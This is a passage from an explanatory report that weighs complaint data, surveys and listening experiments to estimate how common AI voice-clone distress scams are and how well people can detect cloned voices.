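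The Microsoft study is more useful on who scammers pretend to be. Half of the scams reported to AARP's helpline in 2025 involved impostors. In 20,400 of these reports the scammer posed as a business or government agency, and in only 700 as a family member. The 700 include calls with no sign of AI, so distress scams using a cloned voice must be even rarer among these reports.

Scams involving an emergency with a relative or friend are even rarer in the BBB's data. They made up about 0.1% of the more than 146,000 scam reports it published in 2025, or roughly 150 reports. Some 28% of these people lost money, with a median loss of $500, though this median is based on only about 40 people. Victims of the Massachusetts ring lost an average of roughly $12,500. The two figures can differ this much because a few very large losses raise an average without changing the median, and because prosecutors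 tend to pursue rings that take large sums. Either figure alone would give a badly distorted idea of the typical case.

The share of reports about family impostors also depends on the type of complaint service. Nearly 100,000 people reported a scam to AARP's helpline in 2025, according to Senior Planet's *2025's Top Scams*, so the 700 reports of family impostors make up around 0.7% of the total, or slightly more if Microsoft's data ended before December. This is about seven times the BBB's share. AARP's helpline serves older people, the usual targets of the grandparent scam, whereas more than a quarter of the BBB's reports come from people whose online purchases never arrived or weren't what they had ordered.

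The BBB's figures are also some evidence against the idea that AI has made scams in general more effective. The share of reports that included a loss fell from 44.4% in 2024 to 39.8% in 2025, and the median loss fell from $130 to $93. Over the same year, total losses reported to the FBI rose by 26%. But the declines in the BBB's figures may reflect a change in which scams people reported. Text message scams grew from 9.8% of reports to 14.9%, and phishing, where only 6.6% of people reported losing money, also became more common. An increase in crude messages that most people ignore would lower the average success rate even if more elaborate scams were becoming more effective.

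### Comparing official totals

For 2024, the Senate Aging Committee cites two figures for reported losses among people aged 60 and over: $2.4 billion from the FTC and $4.8 billion from the FBI. The agencies have separate complaint forms and categories, and many victims contact only one of them. Each total therefore leaves out many people, but adding the two would count some people twice.

The FTC and FBI figures are closer for investment scams, the largest category. AARP gives the FTC's 2025 figure as $7.9 billion, compared with the FBI's $8.6 billion. This suggests that the prominence of investment fraud isn't just a result of how the FBI's website collects complaints. The FTC's figure covers investment scams of every kind, so it doesn't provide a second measurement of AI's role.

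Some published figures for AI are much larger. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026), a study that sorted 102,054 BBB reports into 18 kinds of scam, gives a figure of over $17 billion for "AI-enabled impersonation scams" in its introduction. That is 19 times the FBI's $893 million total for all AI-linked crime, and nearly as much as the $17.7 billion the FBI counted for all internet-enabled fraud in 2025. The two AI figures can't measure the same thing. The larger one might include other countries or unreported losses, and there is reason to be wary of it without knowing how anyone decided that AI was involved.

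International comparisons are weaker still. *A Survey of Scam Exposure, Victimization, Types, Vectors, and Reporting* (2024) notes that the United States, Britain, Australia and South Korea all collect data on scams, but concludes that "we do not have a good quantitative understanding of scams at a global level". The official totals often measure different things. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator can draw on customers' refund claims to their banks, which customers have good reason to make when the bank will probably pay. An American who was tricked into sending the money herself often has little to gain by filling in the FBI's form. Higher reported losses in one country may therefore mean that scams are more common there, or that victims have more reason to report them. The BBB's data cover Canada and the United States through one system, but the people who use it choose to do so and don't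 represent either population.

Losses in pounds and Canadian or Australian dollars are easy to convert into US dollars, but a fair comparison would also need the same definition of a distress scam, the same treatment of businesses and failed attempts, and an estimate of each country's reporting rate. Counting scams that involve AI separately would need a common rule for deciding which cases qualify.

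### How much goes unreported

The reporting rate is probably the largest source of uncertainty in all these totals. The Senate Aging Committee attributes low reporting to embarrassment, confusion and the belief that nothing can be done. In *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (2021), Anderson found that only 4.8% of fraud victims complained to a government agency or the Better Business Bureau.

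If this rate applied to the FBI's distress scam losses, $5 million in reports would represent about $104 million in actual losses:

$5 million ÷ 0.048 ≈ $104 million

This calculation only illustrates how far a complaint total could be from the truth. It treats the 4.8%, which is a share of victims, as a share of money. People who lose a lot are more likely to complain than people who lose $40 on a fake pair of shoes, so the method could greatly exaggerate the missing losses.

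It could also be too low. Anderson's rate covers complaints to any government agency or the BBB, not just the FBI's website. The share of victims who complain to the FBI must be smaller, which would make the multiplier larger. Anderson's rate also describes consumer fraud in general. Victims of distress scams might report more often than usual, because they normally learn the truth within hours and their families get involved, or less often, because they are ashamed of having been fooled by a stranger posing as their grandson.

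The $104 million figure is also uncertain because it is unclear what the $5 million covers. If the $5 million includes every distress scam, so does the $104 million, and the part involving voice clones could be much smaller. If it includes only complaints that mention AI, the calculation also multiplies victims' mistakes about whether AI was used.

The FTC estimates that older adults' true fraud losses in 2024 may have been as high as $81.5 billion, compared with the $2.4 billion reported, according to the Senate Aging Committee. That upper figure is 34 times the reported losses, whereas a 4.8% reporting rate implies a multiplier of about 21. For distress scams, the FTC's multiplier would give total losses of $170 million, compared with $104 million using the 4.8% rate. The difference comes entirely from assumptions about people who never complained.

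A total of $104 million would correspond to about 8,300 victims a year if each lost $12,500, as in the Massachusetts case, or about 19,000 if each lost $5,400, as Del Mastro did. The United States has around 130 million households, so on these rough assumptions a successful distress scam would be serious but uncommon, affecting between one household in 16,000 and one in 7,000 each year. Many more families could receive such a call and hang up, and almost none of them would appear in loss statistics.

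## What surveys show, and why their figures differ

Surveys are the obvious way to find out how common voice cloning scams are, because they can reach people who never complained to anyone. Several companies have run such surveys and report that about a quarter of people have come across a voice cloning scam. Pollsters and government agencies have run larger and more careful surveys of fraud, but these barely cover AI.

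### The "one in four" figure

An early source of the one-in-four figure is *Beware the Artificial Impostor* (2023) by McAfee, which sells security software. In April 2023, a market research company emailed invitations to an online questionnaire, which 7,054 adults in seven countries completed, about 1,000 in each. The question was "Have you or someone you know experienced an AI Voice Scam?" Some 10% said it had happened to them and another 15% said it had happened to someone they knew, which McAfee added together to get a quarter.

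The second group makes the total hard to interpret, because many people can report the same call. Suppose only 1% of people had received such a call, and everyone had 15 friends and relatives who would tell them about one. The chance that at least one of the 15 had received a call is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%, close to McAfee's 15%.

In August 2024, Starling Bank, a British online bank, and Mortar Research surveyed more than 3,000 UK adults about their personal experience, and 28% reported a voice cloning scam in the previous 12 months. News outlets worded this result differently. CNN (2024) reported that these people said they had been targeted, while The Independent's *AI voice cloning scam warning issued by bank* says they believed they had "potentially" been targeted. The bank's own *Safe Phrases* says they "believe" they were.

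According to CNN, 46% of the same respondents did not know such scams existed. If none of them also claimed to have received such a call, more than half of those who had heard of the scam believed a scammer had tried it on them within a year. Starling also writes that voice cloning "isn't an issue our customers have reported". If 28% of the country had really received such a call, a bank would expect to hear from at least a few customers who paid, even though people rarely ring their bank about a call they ignored.

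Later company surveys give similar figures. McAfee's 2024 follow-up found that 26% of people had encountered a deepfake scam in the past 12 months, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *McAfee study reveals concerns about the impact of AI-generated deepfakes*. Hiya, which sells call protection, surveyed over 12,000 people in six countries between December 2025 and January 2026. Its *State of the Call 2026* (2026) reports that one in four Americans said they had received a deepfake voice call in the past year. Across all six countries the share was 31%, and another 15% didn't know. Hiya's *AI is making voice fraud worse both in volume and in targeting* defines these as calls in which scammers clone the voice of someone the victim recognises.

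Truecaller's *AI Scams Are Breaking the Way America Talks* (2026) gives 29.7% for a sample of 1,614 US adults. But Truecaller, which makes a caller identification app, also counted calls that imitated celebrities and public figures, so a recorded message in a fake politician's voice would qualify.

These results don't confirm one another, because McAfee's first figure includes acquaintances, its second isn't limited to voices, and Truecaller's isn't limited to relatives. *Evaluating AI-Enabled deception vulnerability amongst Sub-Saharan-Africa migrants* (Oluwasanya, 2026) found that nearly a quarter of respondents had been targeted by an AI scam. It had only 31 respondents, whom Oluwasanya reached through friends and colleagues on LinkedIn and WhatsApp. With so few people, chance alone could move the result by about 15 percentage points either way.

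Others also state the figure with more certainty when they repeat it. OECD's *AI Deepfake Voice Scams Target 1 in 4 Americans* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, presents Hiya's result as a fact about calls, although Hiya reported only what respondents said. The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated.

### How wrong answers inflate a rare event

Imagine that a pollster asks 10,000 people whether a voice clone has called them in the past year. Suppose the true share is 1%, and all 100 of those people say yes. Suppose also that 5% of the other 9,900 wrongly say yes, perhaps because they misread the question or took a human impostor for a clone. That adds 495 people, so the pollster reports 5.95%:

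0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0595

The result, 5.95%, is almost six times the true share, and 83% of the people who said yes are wrong. A larger sample would only give the same inflated figure more precisely.

Some people who heard a clone won't have realised it, but this makes little difference to the result when few people have heard one. If half of the 100 who heard a clone say no, the result falls only to 5.45%.

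The result also changes little when the real number of clone calls changes. If the share of people receiving them doubled to 2%, the result would rise only from 5.95% to 6.9%. If news coverage instead raised the share of wrong answers from 5% to 10%, the result would rise to 10.9% with no increase in calls. The increase from McAfee's 10% in 2023 to Hiya's 31% in 2026 is therefore as hard to interpret as the rise in complaints that mention AI.

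Hiya's figure of 25% for the United States could come from a true rate of 1% if about 24% of everyone else wrongly reported a voice clone call. People have many chances to make this mistake, since Hiya puts the average at 9.9 unwanted calls a week, or about 500 a year. If Americans mistook one in 1,800 of these calls for a voice clone, about 24% of them would have at least one to report by the end of the year.

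The true share could be 1%, but a true share of 10% would also produce a figure of about 25% if 17% of the remaining respondents answered wrongly. Nothing in the company surveys distinguishes between the two cases.

### Surveys with random samples

In a probability sample, researchers choose people at random, so nearly everyone in the population has a chance of being selected. This avoids relying on whoever volunteers for an online questionnaire, but people can still give wrong answers.

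*Online Scams and Attacks in America Today* (Gottfried, Park and Anderson, 2025) reports a survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, of 9,397 adults from a panel recruited through random home addresses. *A Pervasive Threat* (Bera, 2025) analyses answers from 3,812 adults in the Understanding America Study, a University of Southern California panel. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, questioned nearly 13,000 adults in October 2025 and published the fraud results in *Banking* (2026).

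Two government surveys cover crime more directly. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics measures identity theft and published its latest results as *In 2021, 1 in 10 persons had been victims of identity theft* (2023). The Office for National Statistics runs the Crime Survey for England and Wales, whose interviewers visit people aged 16 and over at home.

| Survey | Period | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
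| Understanding America Study | 2024 | Any fraud or scam | 33% of adults |
| Pew | Year to April 2025 | Six kinds of online scam or attack | 32% of adults |
| Federal Reserve | 2025 | Fraud or scams involving the person's money | 20% of adults |
| Bureau of Justice Statistics | 2021 | Misuse of accounts or personal information | 9% of people aged 16 and over |
| Crime Survey for England and Wales | Year to June 2026 | Fraud against individuals | 4.5 million incidents, about 9 per 100 people |

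Much of the difference between the figures comes from what each survey counts. Pew's six kinds include online purchases that never arrived and that the seller didn't refund, which happened to 10% of adults in the past year. Someone with that experience would count in Pew's total but not as a victim of identity theft. Bera warns that even nationally representative surveys ask slightly different questions and were not designed to be compared.

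Memory also affects the results, because people tend to recall an older incident as more recent than it was. *Victims of Identity Theft, 2018* (Bureau of Justice Statistics, 2021) calls this error telescoping. It is especially likely with identity theft, because a victim may not know when the misuse began. Pew probably reduces the error by letting people choose between "in the past 12 months" and "more than 12 months ago", so that they can report an older incident without placing it in the past year.

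None of these surveys measures voice cloning scams. Pew's only question about AI was whether its increased use will make online scams more common. Pew Research Center's *Internet Topline* (2025) shows that 68% said it will and 20% were unsure. These answers are predictions rather than records of what has happened to anyone. The Federal Reserve does not separate scams by method. The identity theft figures date from 2021, before voice cloning was cheap, and group cases by the type of account misused.

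The Crime Survey allows a rough check on the company figures because interviewers ask how the criminal made contact. The Office for National Statistics estimated that there were 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025. The criminal made no contact in 79% of them, and 39% of the rest began with a phone call. That is about 344,000 frauds, or seven for every 1,000 people aged 16 and over. They include every kind of phone fraud, from fake investments to fake parcel deliveries, so there must be fewer distress scams, and fewer still that used a cloned voice.

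Starling's 28% is 40 times as high. An interviewer may not record a fraud when someone simply hung up, which could explain part of the gap. But the two figures suggest that very few of the calls in Starling's survey, whatever they were, got far enough to count as a crime.

### From a call to a loss

If Ruth Talbot, the invented grandmother, hangs up on a scammer posing as Ben, he has targeted her. If she believes him and drives to the bank, he has deceived her, and if she hands over the cash, she has lost money. Surveys that count her as a victim in all three cases overstate the harm.

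Far more people receive scam calls than lose money to scams. Pew found that 68% of Americans get scam phone calls at least weekly. Only 8% said that a scam email, text or call had led them to give away personal information in the past year, and 21% had ever lost money to an online scam.

About 8% of adults experienced fraud that didn't involve a credit card, according to the Federal Reserve's data. Of these, 65% initially lost money and 35% didn't get all of it back, or about 5% and 3% of all adults. The median initial loss was $500.

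McAfee reports a very different pattern, with 77% of victims of AI voice scams losing money. In the United States, 14% of respondents said such a scam had happened to them. If the 77% applies there too, about 11% of American adults had lost money to a voice clone by April 2023. That would be about half of the 21% who told Pew two years later that they had ever lost money to an online scam, which Pew defines to include phone scams. That share seems too high for such a new technique. Only 28% of people who reported a family emergency scam to the Better Business Bureau in 2025, with or without AI, lost money.

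Truecaller's figures raise a similar doubt, since 24.8% of its respondents said they had lost money in the past year alone. According to Digital IT News' *Truecaller Report*, 53% of those who lost money had received a deepfake call, compared with 22% of those whom scammers targeted without success. Truecaller concludes that AI is a significant factor in who gets deceived, which may be right. But people who have lost money also have a reason to think the scam was sophisticated, and a careless respondent who ticks "yes" to everything would be counted as having both lost money and received a deepfake call.

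Even in a good survey, one answer can greatly change the estimate of national losses. The Federal Reserve estimates that people lost $100 billion in 2025 to fraud that didn't involve credit cards, and recovered $44 billion of it. Each respondent represents roughly 20,000 adults, so one person with an average survey weight who reported losing $5 million would add another $100 billion to the total. One respondent did report a loss of that size. The Federal Reserve left that answer out of its tables of loss sizes, but does not mention leaving it out of the national total.

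### Age and victimisation

In Pew's survey, 26% of Americans under 30 said they had lost money to an online scam at some point, compared with 15% of those aged 65 and over, even though the older group had had many more years in which to do so. Yet 84% of respondents said people aged 65 and over were very or extremely likely to fall for an online scam, while 22% said so of people aged 30 and under.

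In the Federal Reserve's survey, 26% of people aged 60 and over experienced fraud in 2025, compared with 13% of those under 30. Nearly all of the difference comes from credit card fraud, which customers typically don't have to pay for. Other fraud affected 9% of the oldest group and 7% of the youngest. The Office for National Statistics included age in its model of who becomes a fraud victim, but does not list it among the traits associated with higher or lower risk. Women and people with a disability were more likely to be victims.

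Older fraud victims tend to lose more money than younger ones. The Federal Reserve puts the median initial loss from fraud that did not involve credit cards at $800 for people aged 60 and over, and $400 for those under 45. The gap is wider among the largest losses, with one in ten victims losing at least $15,000 in the older group and at least $3,000 in the younger. This is probably because older people have more savings to take. *It's Like Not Being Able to Read and Write* (Gruben, Sheil and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pattern in earlier research, which found that scammers take more from older adults on average but do not necessarily target them more often.

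These results may not hold for distress scams. The victims in the Massachusetts case were 84 on average, because the callers were looking for grandparents. General surveys include too few such cases for them to show up in a breakdown by age, and the Crime Survey leaves out care homes. People with dementia are also less likely to complete an interview or to know that someone has cheated them.

### Agreement and conflict with complaint counts

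Surveys confirm that complaint counts miss most fraud. In England and Wales, people reported 348,944 frauds directly to the national reporting service in the year to June 2026, about one for every 13 estimated by the Crime Survey. The Bureau of Justice Statistics found that 7% of identity theft victims told the police, while 67% told a bank or card company. Pew found a higher rate of reporting to the police, 26%, among people who had lost money online, and 42% among those whose finances suffered a great deal or a fair amount. People with more serious losses therefore seem more likely to report them.

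The trends are less consistent. Losses reported to the FBI grew by 26% in 2025, but in the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households (SHED)*, the share of adults who reported fraud was 21% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. Perhaps a similar number of victims lost more each, or more of them complained to the FBI. In the Crime Survey, fraud rose by 11% in the year to June 2026 because of growth in bank and credit account fraud. In the previous year's data, 90% of cases in that category involved no contact with the criminal, so voice cloning can't have played much part in those cases.

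The survey and complaint figures conflict most on voice cloning. If Hiya is right, about 66 million American adults received a cloned voice call in a year. The rough estimate from FBI complaints was 8,300 to 19,000 victims of distress scams a year, with or without AI. Both could be true only if the callers reached at least 3,500 people for each one who paid. Spam email can make money at such odds, but a caller who first has to find a recording of each target's relative probably can't. The odds would still be poor even if the complaint-based estimate were ten times too low.

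More likely, most of the 66 million heard something else, such as a robocall with a synthetic voice or a stranger pretending to be a grandson. A survey could test this by asking a random sample whether the caller claimed to be a particular relative, whether the voice sounded like that person, and whether the relative later confirmed that they hadn't called. The answers wouldn't prove that a model made the voice, but they would exclude most calls that plainly had nothing to do with cloning.

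## Listening experiments: can people tell a cloned voice?

People who report voice-clone calls in surveys usually can't check whether the voice was cloned. In a listening experiment, the researchers make the clones themselves, so they know which clips are fake and can count both the clones mistaken for real voices and the real voices mistaken for clones. Most of these experiments use strangers' voices, but a family would rather know whether someone like Ruth Talbot, the invented grandmother, could tell her grandson Ben's voice from a clone of it.

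### Clones of 220 strangers

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 Americans using the same commercial service that had produced a fake President Biden voice for a robocall to New Hampshire voters in January 2024. They then played real and cloned clips to 604 people in two experiments.

In the identity experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips with different words and decided whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some of the voices might be synthetic. When one clip was real and the other was its clone, they judged the two to be the same person about 80% of the time. The typical listener called two real people with similar voices the same person in only 11% of cases, so listeners weren't just answering "same" to everything.

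The other 300 people heard two examples each of real and AI-generated voices, then listened to one clip at a time and said which kind it was. They identified clones correctly 60.8% of the time and real voices 67.4% of the time. Accuracy varied a lot between listeners, and 21% of them did no better than chance on the clones.

The identity result is more worrying for families, because Ruth would normally ask herself whether the voice on the phone was Ben's, not whether it was synthetic. But the listeners in that experiment had only a few seconds of a stranger's real voice to compare with the clone, while Ruth has known Ben's voice for many years.

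The clips lasted about five seconds on average. People judged the longer ones more accurately, and they did better with unscripted speech than with sentences read aloud. In a follow-up with 30 new listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips, 77% for unscripted ones, and 83% for clips in which the speaker read out a question and then answered it. The unscripted clips tended to be longer, so the researchers couldn't fully separate the effect of length from the effect of unscripted speech.

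Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking by asking open-ended questions. This might well make a clone easier to notice, but unlike a call-back, it also gives a scammer more time to manipulate Ruth.

Many listeners said they relied on inflection, breathing or background noise, but the researchers found that background noise did not significantly affect performance. The best fifth of listeners paid more attention to the pace of speech, while the worst fifth relied on breathing as much as on inflection. Only six recordings were identified correctly by every listener. All six were of real people, five of them speaking unscripted, and contained "ums", mouth clicks and audible noise. Listeners may therefore have been better at recognising the imperfections of real speech than at spotting flaws in a clone.

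### Combining hits and false alarms

To separate a listener's suspicion from her ability, psychologists combine the hit rate and the false alarm rate into a measure called d′ ("d-prime").

Suppose every clip gives the listener some impression of fakeness. Clones give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, and the listener says "fake" whenever the impression passes a certain threshold. If she lowers the threshold, both her hits and her false alarms go up. The measure d′ is the distance between the average impression from clones and the average impression from real voices, in standard deviations, and it stays the same wherever she sets the threshold:

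d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. With the average rates from the Berkeley experiment, this gives:

d′ = z(0.608) − z(0.326) ≈ 0.274 − (−0.451) ≈ 0.73

A d′ of zero means that listeners can't tell real voices from cloned ones. At a d′ of 0.73, someone who heard a real clip and a cloned one, and had to pick the clone, would be right about 70% of the time. This figure is rough because it treats 300 listeners as one average person.

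The formula also implies that if these listeners became wary enough to catch 80% of the clones, they would call about 55% of the real voices fake.

Now suppose that Ruth gets a tearful call and thinks there is an even chance that the voice is a clone. If she has an average ear and decides that the voice is fake, the probability rises from 50% to 65%:

0.608 ÷ (0.608 + 0.326) ≈ 0.65

If a grandmother decides that a caller's voice is really her grandson's, there is still a 37% chance that it is a clone. Whether she judges it real or cloned, her judgment is not a good enough reason to send thousands of dollars or to abandon a grandson who may really be in trouble.

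### Cleaner clips and scam scripts

Lavan and colleagues found that listeners were even worse at telling the difference. They had 50 people in Britain judge 40 human recordings and 40 voice clones. The listeners called 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices human. That means they correctly identified 42% of the clones (hits) and mistook 38% of the real voices for clones (false alarms). The resulting d′, a measure of how well listeners can tell the two apart, was 0.10, which could easily be zero, or no ability at all.

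The researchers then tested another 50 people and added 40 generic AI voices that weren't copies of anyone. Listeners judged 70% of the clones and 72% of the real voices to be human, and d′ was 0.13. The generic voices were much easier to spot, since listeners judged only 39% of them to be human.

The way the researchers prepared the clips probably explains much of the gap between 0.73 and 0.10. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, clicks and background noise from both the real recordings and the clones, and avoided recordings with obvious reading mistakes. Features like these gave away the six recordings that everyone in the Berkeley experiment got right. All the speakers also read set sentences. Ben's real calls would include breaths and hesitations, so the Berkeley clips are more like them in this respect.

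Convincing clones also made people doubt real voices. When Lavan and colleagues mixed 40 human recordings with voice clones, listeners judged 62% of the real voices to be human. In a separate experiment, which mixed the same recordings with generic AI voices only, the figure was 81%. If families come to expect clones, they may reject more real calls for help.

A generic AI voice would be enough to play the fake lawyer in a distress scam. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested such voices in scam scripts. Its 22 American listeners heard 16 short openings of calls about bank fraud, unpaid tax, a lottery and a prize. Two commercial AI voices and two men recruited online spoke the same words, sometimes calmly and sometimes urgently.

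The listeners got an average of six clips right, or 37.5%. The researchers call this worse than chance, but people could answer "unsure", which counted as wrong. Someone who answered "unsure" for a quarter of the clips and guessed the rest would also score 37.5% on average. Their d′, a measure of how well they could tell real voices from cloned ones, is a better guide, and it was close to zero.

Many of these listeners treated pauses and "ums" as signs of a real person. The researchers had written the same hesitations into everyone's script, so the AI voices had them too. The two men were reading scripted "ums", which can sound stilted. This may partly explain why listeners called five of the men's eight recordings AI more often than human. With only four voices in the experiment, the result may not hold for AI voices in general, especially as Lavan's listeners found generic voices fairly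 easy to spot.

Some people also labelled a clip AI because they assumed that a bank would use an automated system anyway, so they didn't see a synthetic voice as a sign of fraud. Even a listener who could always recognise a synthetic voice would still have to work out whether the call was a scam.

### Distraction and practice

Victims of distress scams don't listen with their full attention. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of distraction by playing real and cloned clips of four newsreaders to 30 volunteers aged 20 to 36. The volunteers only listened in one round, and in another they also watched a stream of digits and pressed a button whenever a 3 followed a 1.

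Participants got 68% of the clips right without the digits and 66% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They got 75% right when they watched news footage while listening. The footage always came last, so practice may have helped, although scores did not clearly improve between the earlier rounds.

This tells us little about panic, because a woman who believes her grandson is in jail is under a different kind of strain. Only 11 of the 30 volunteers found the task easier without the digits, and six found it easier with them. The distraction may also have affected people differently, because their scores on the clones became more spread out, with the standard deviation rising from 17 to 24 percentage points.

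In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training helps people tell AI speech from human speech. Thirty native Mandarin speakers judged 297 recordings of sentences, spent about 12 minutes hearing longer recordings labelled "human" or "AI", and then judged another 297. Electrodes on their scalps recorded brain activity.

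Before the training, the researchers found no reliable difference between the brain's responses to real and cloned speech. Afterwards the responses differed, starting about 55 milliseconds after the sound, but the listeners' answers barely improved. Their d′, a measure of how well they told real from cloned speech, rose from 0.27 to 0.34 for the best clones and from 0.51 to 0.76 for a cruder set. Neither change was statistically significant once the researchers had corrected for multiple comparisons.

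The training made people more likely to answer "AI". Two-thirds of the labelled recordings were synthetic, so the listeners may only have learned to expect more fakes. A family that learned only this would catch more clones but also hang up on more real relatives.

The training was also short, and nobody told the listeners which of their answers were wrong. A longer course with feedback might work better, and Gohsen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training did help. But the other evidence isn't encouraging. The 41% of Bhatti's listeners who had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes got an average of 6.4 out of 16 clips right, compared with 6.0 for the whole group.

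Hearing examples first also helped only slightly with older clones. *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) tested 529 people with synthetic speech in English and Mandarin, and played five labelled fakes to about half of them beforehand. Participants who heard one clip at a time identified 73% of the fakes and 67.8% of the real recordings. Others heard a real and a fake version of the same sentence together, and picked out the fake 86% of the time, but someone who gets a scam call can't make that comparison. The experiment used only one speaker in each language, so it can't show how much the results depend on the voice.

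| Experiment | Voices | Clones called fake | Real voices called fake | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mai and colleagues | One reader per language | 73% | 32% | 1.07 |
| Gohsen and colleagues | Four newsreaders | 63% | 30% | 0.86 |
| Barrington and colleagues | 220 strangers | 61% | 33% | 0.73 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices only | 40 strangers | 42% | 38% | 0.10 |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic voices added | The same 40 strangers | 30% | 28% | 0.13 |

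The d′ values in the first three rows come from average rates, while Lavan and colleagues calculated theirs separately for each listener. Listeners in the newsreader experiment, the newest one, did better than those in the Berkeley experiment, so the table does not show a steady decline since 2023 in people's ability to detect clones. The cloning software and the preparation of the clips seem to matter at least as much as the year. Gohsen and colleagues report from earlier research that the choice of synthesis method alone can change average accuracy by up to 20%.

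### Voices people know well

Ruth has an advantage over nearly all of these listeners because she knows the voice. Kanber, Lally and colleagues (2025) report in *Representations of personally-familiar voices are better resolved in the brain* that the brain represents such voices more distinctly. This probably helps at least a little against a clone, but there is little direct evidence of how much.

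Understanding AI's *I cloned my voice with AI and my mother couldn’t tell* describes the most encouraging result, from an informal test by the journalist Timothy B. Lee. Lee recorded 12 paragraphs from one of his articles, reading seven himself and using a clone of his voice for the other five. His mother classified only five of the 12 correctly, but his wife, sister, brother and mother-in-law got all 12 right, and his father got ten. Someone guessing would get all 12 right about once in 4,096 attempts, so luck can't explain the four perfect scores.

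People who didn't know Lee well were right only 54% of the time. At least two of them got every paragraph wrong, which is as unlikely by guessing as getting every one right. They had apparently noticed that the recording contained two voices but mistook the clone for the real Lee. His relatives had the same clues and also knew what he sounded like.

This makes the test easier than a phone call. Lee's relatives could compare his real voice with the clone within one recording, while Ruth would hear only one voice and have to compare it with her memory of Ben's. The software was also an early commercial product, and Lee had given it 30 minutes of his speech.

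An older German experiment was less encouraging. For *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes* (2021), Barnekow, Binder and colleagues cloned the voice of a professor at their university and played ten real and eleven fake recordings to 102 people. Students who knew him in person detected 63% of the fakes, and students who knew him only from online lectures detected 55%. His colleagues detected 27%, as did the remaining group, about two-thirds of whom didn't know his voice at all.

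The colleagues did not do well, which suggests that familiarity was not the main influence. The students were younger, worked with computers and may have tried harder, which could explain their lead. Each of the three groups that knew him had only 14 to 19 people. The percentages also don't measure plain accuracy, because the researchers gave answers such as "rather fake" half the weight of a firm answer and left out "no idea". They had also added noise, echo and other effects to the real recordings so that sound quality wouldn't give away the answer.

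Knowing a celebrity's voice doesn't seem to help people much in telling whether a clip is cloned. *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese* (López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 native Spanish speakers with interview clips of Spanish public figures. Listeners classified 76.7% of the clips correctly when they knew the voice and 73.9% when they didn't, not a significant difference. The researchers contrast this with a 2021 survey of 200 people, in which accuracy was about 50% for unfamiliar voices and 80% for familiar ones.

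The conflict may come partly from what "familiar" means. Someone can recognise an actor after hearing a few interviews, but Ruth has heard Ben tired, bored, joking and ill. López-Jareño and colleagues call for tests with the voices of friends and acquaintances. Their results suggest two other advantages for a relative. Listeners did better in their own language than in Japanese, and in Spanish they got 74.5% of interview clips right but only 57.5% of audiobook clips, so spontaneous speech again seems to have been harder to fake.

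*Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* (2025) comes closer to the family situation. The researchers recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Of these speakers, 47 then rated recordings and clones of their own voice and their friend's for qualities such as trustworthiness and competence. Another 47 people, who knew none of the speakers, rated the same voices.

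The strangers tended to rate the clones higher than the real recordings. People who knew the voices rated the clones lower than the recordings or about the same, and gave higher ratings to clones they thought sounded more like the original. This suggests that friends notice something in a poor copy that strangers miss. But nobody asked them to pick out the fakes, and a friend can find a voice less attractive without suspecting that a machine made it.

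Close relatives probably detect clones better than strangers do. The best evidence is Lee's family, but that is only one family, listening to clones made with 2023 software. The professor's test used even older clones. None of these experiments shows how well a parent or grandparent can detect a good clone made in 2026.

A listener's confidence is not a reliable sign that they are right, either. In the Spanish experiment, people who felt surer were more often right. But Gohsen and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confidence and accuracy, 0.06 without the digits and 0.17 with them. Bhatti's listeners were often "very confident" when they were wrong.

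### What laboratory clips leave out

The biggest difference from a real scam is probably that the listeners expect fakes. In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers told listeners that some voices were synthetic, and often about half were. Ruth gets almost no cloned calls, so she has little reason to be on guard and would catch fewer clones than a laboratory listener with equally good hearing. She would also raise far fewer false alarms, because people normally suspect far fewer than a third of their relatives' calls of being fake.

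In the identity experiment by Barrington and colleagues, nobody mentioned AI, so listeners were not prompted to suspect a clone. They usually judged the clone and the real voice to be the same person. Simulated scam calls that use a relative's cloned voice are closer to real scams, but they mainly test whether people comply rather than whether they can tell the voice is cloned.

Better sound quality also makes clones easier to detect in the laboratory. The Berkeley clips kept much more of the sound than an ordinary phone line does. A phone call can hide small flaws in a clone and make a real voice sound odd, so d′ would probably fall. But a poor line may not make the scammer's message much harder to understand. The Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* (2026) describes research in which people found clones easier to understand in noise than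 the original speakers. That finding is about understanding the words, not judging whether the voice is fake.

A person's real voice also changes from one call to the next. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Bell Laboratories researchers who tried to identify enemy radio operators by their speech during the Second World War already knew that the same person could sound different because of the microphone, the line, the situation or strong emotion. If a clone of Ben sounds slightly wrong, Ruth can easily put it down to crying or a borrowed phone. She could also mistake the real Ben for a clone, because he might sound unlike himself after an accident.

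Fear could make a cloned voice either harder or easier to detect than these experiments suggest. A frightened listener has less attention to spare and a strong reason to act, which should make a clone harder to detect. But the clips in the experiments mostly contain calm speech, and some cloning systems have captured emotion poorly, so a sobbing clone could be less convincing than the clips were. Even so, a clone may not need to be a close likeness to deceive someone.

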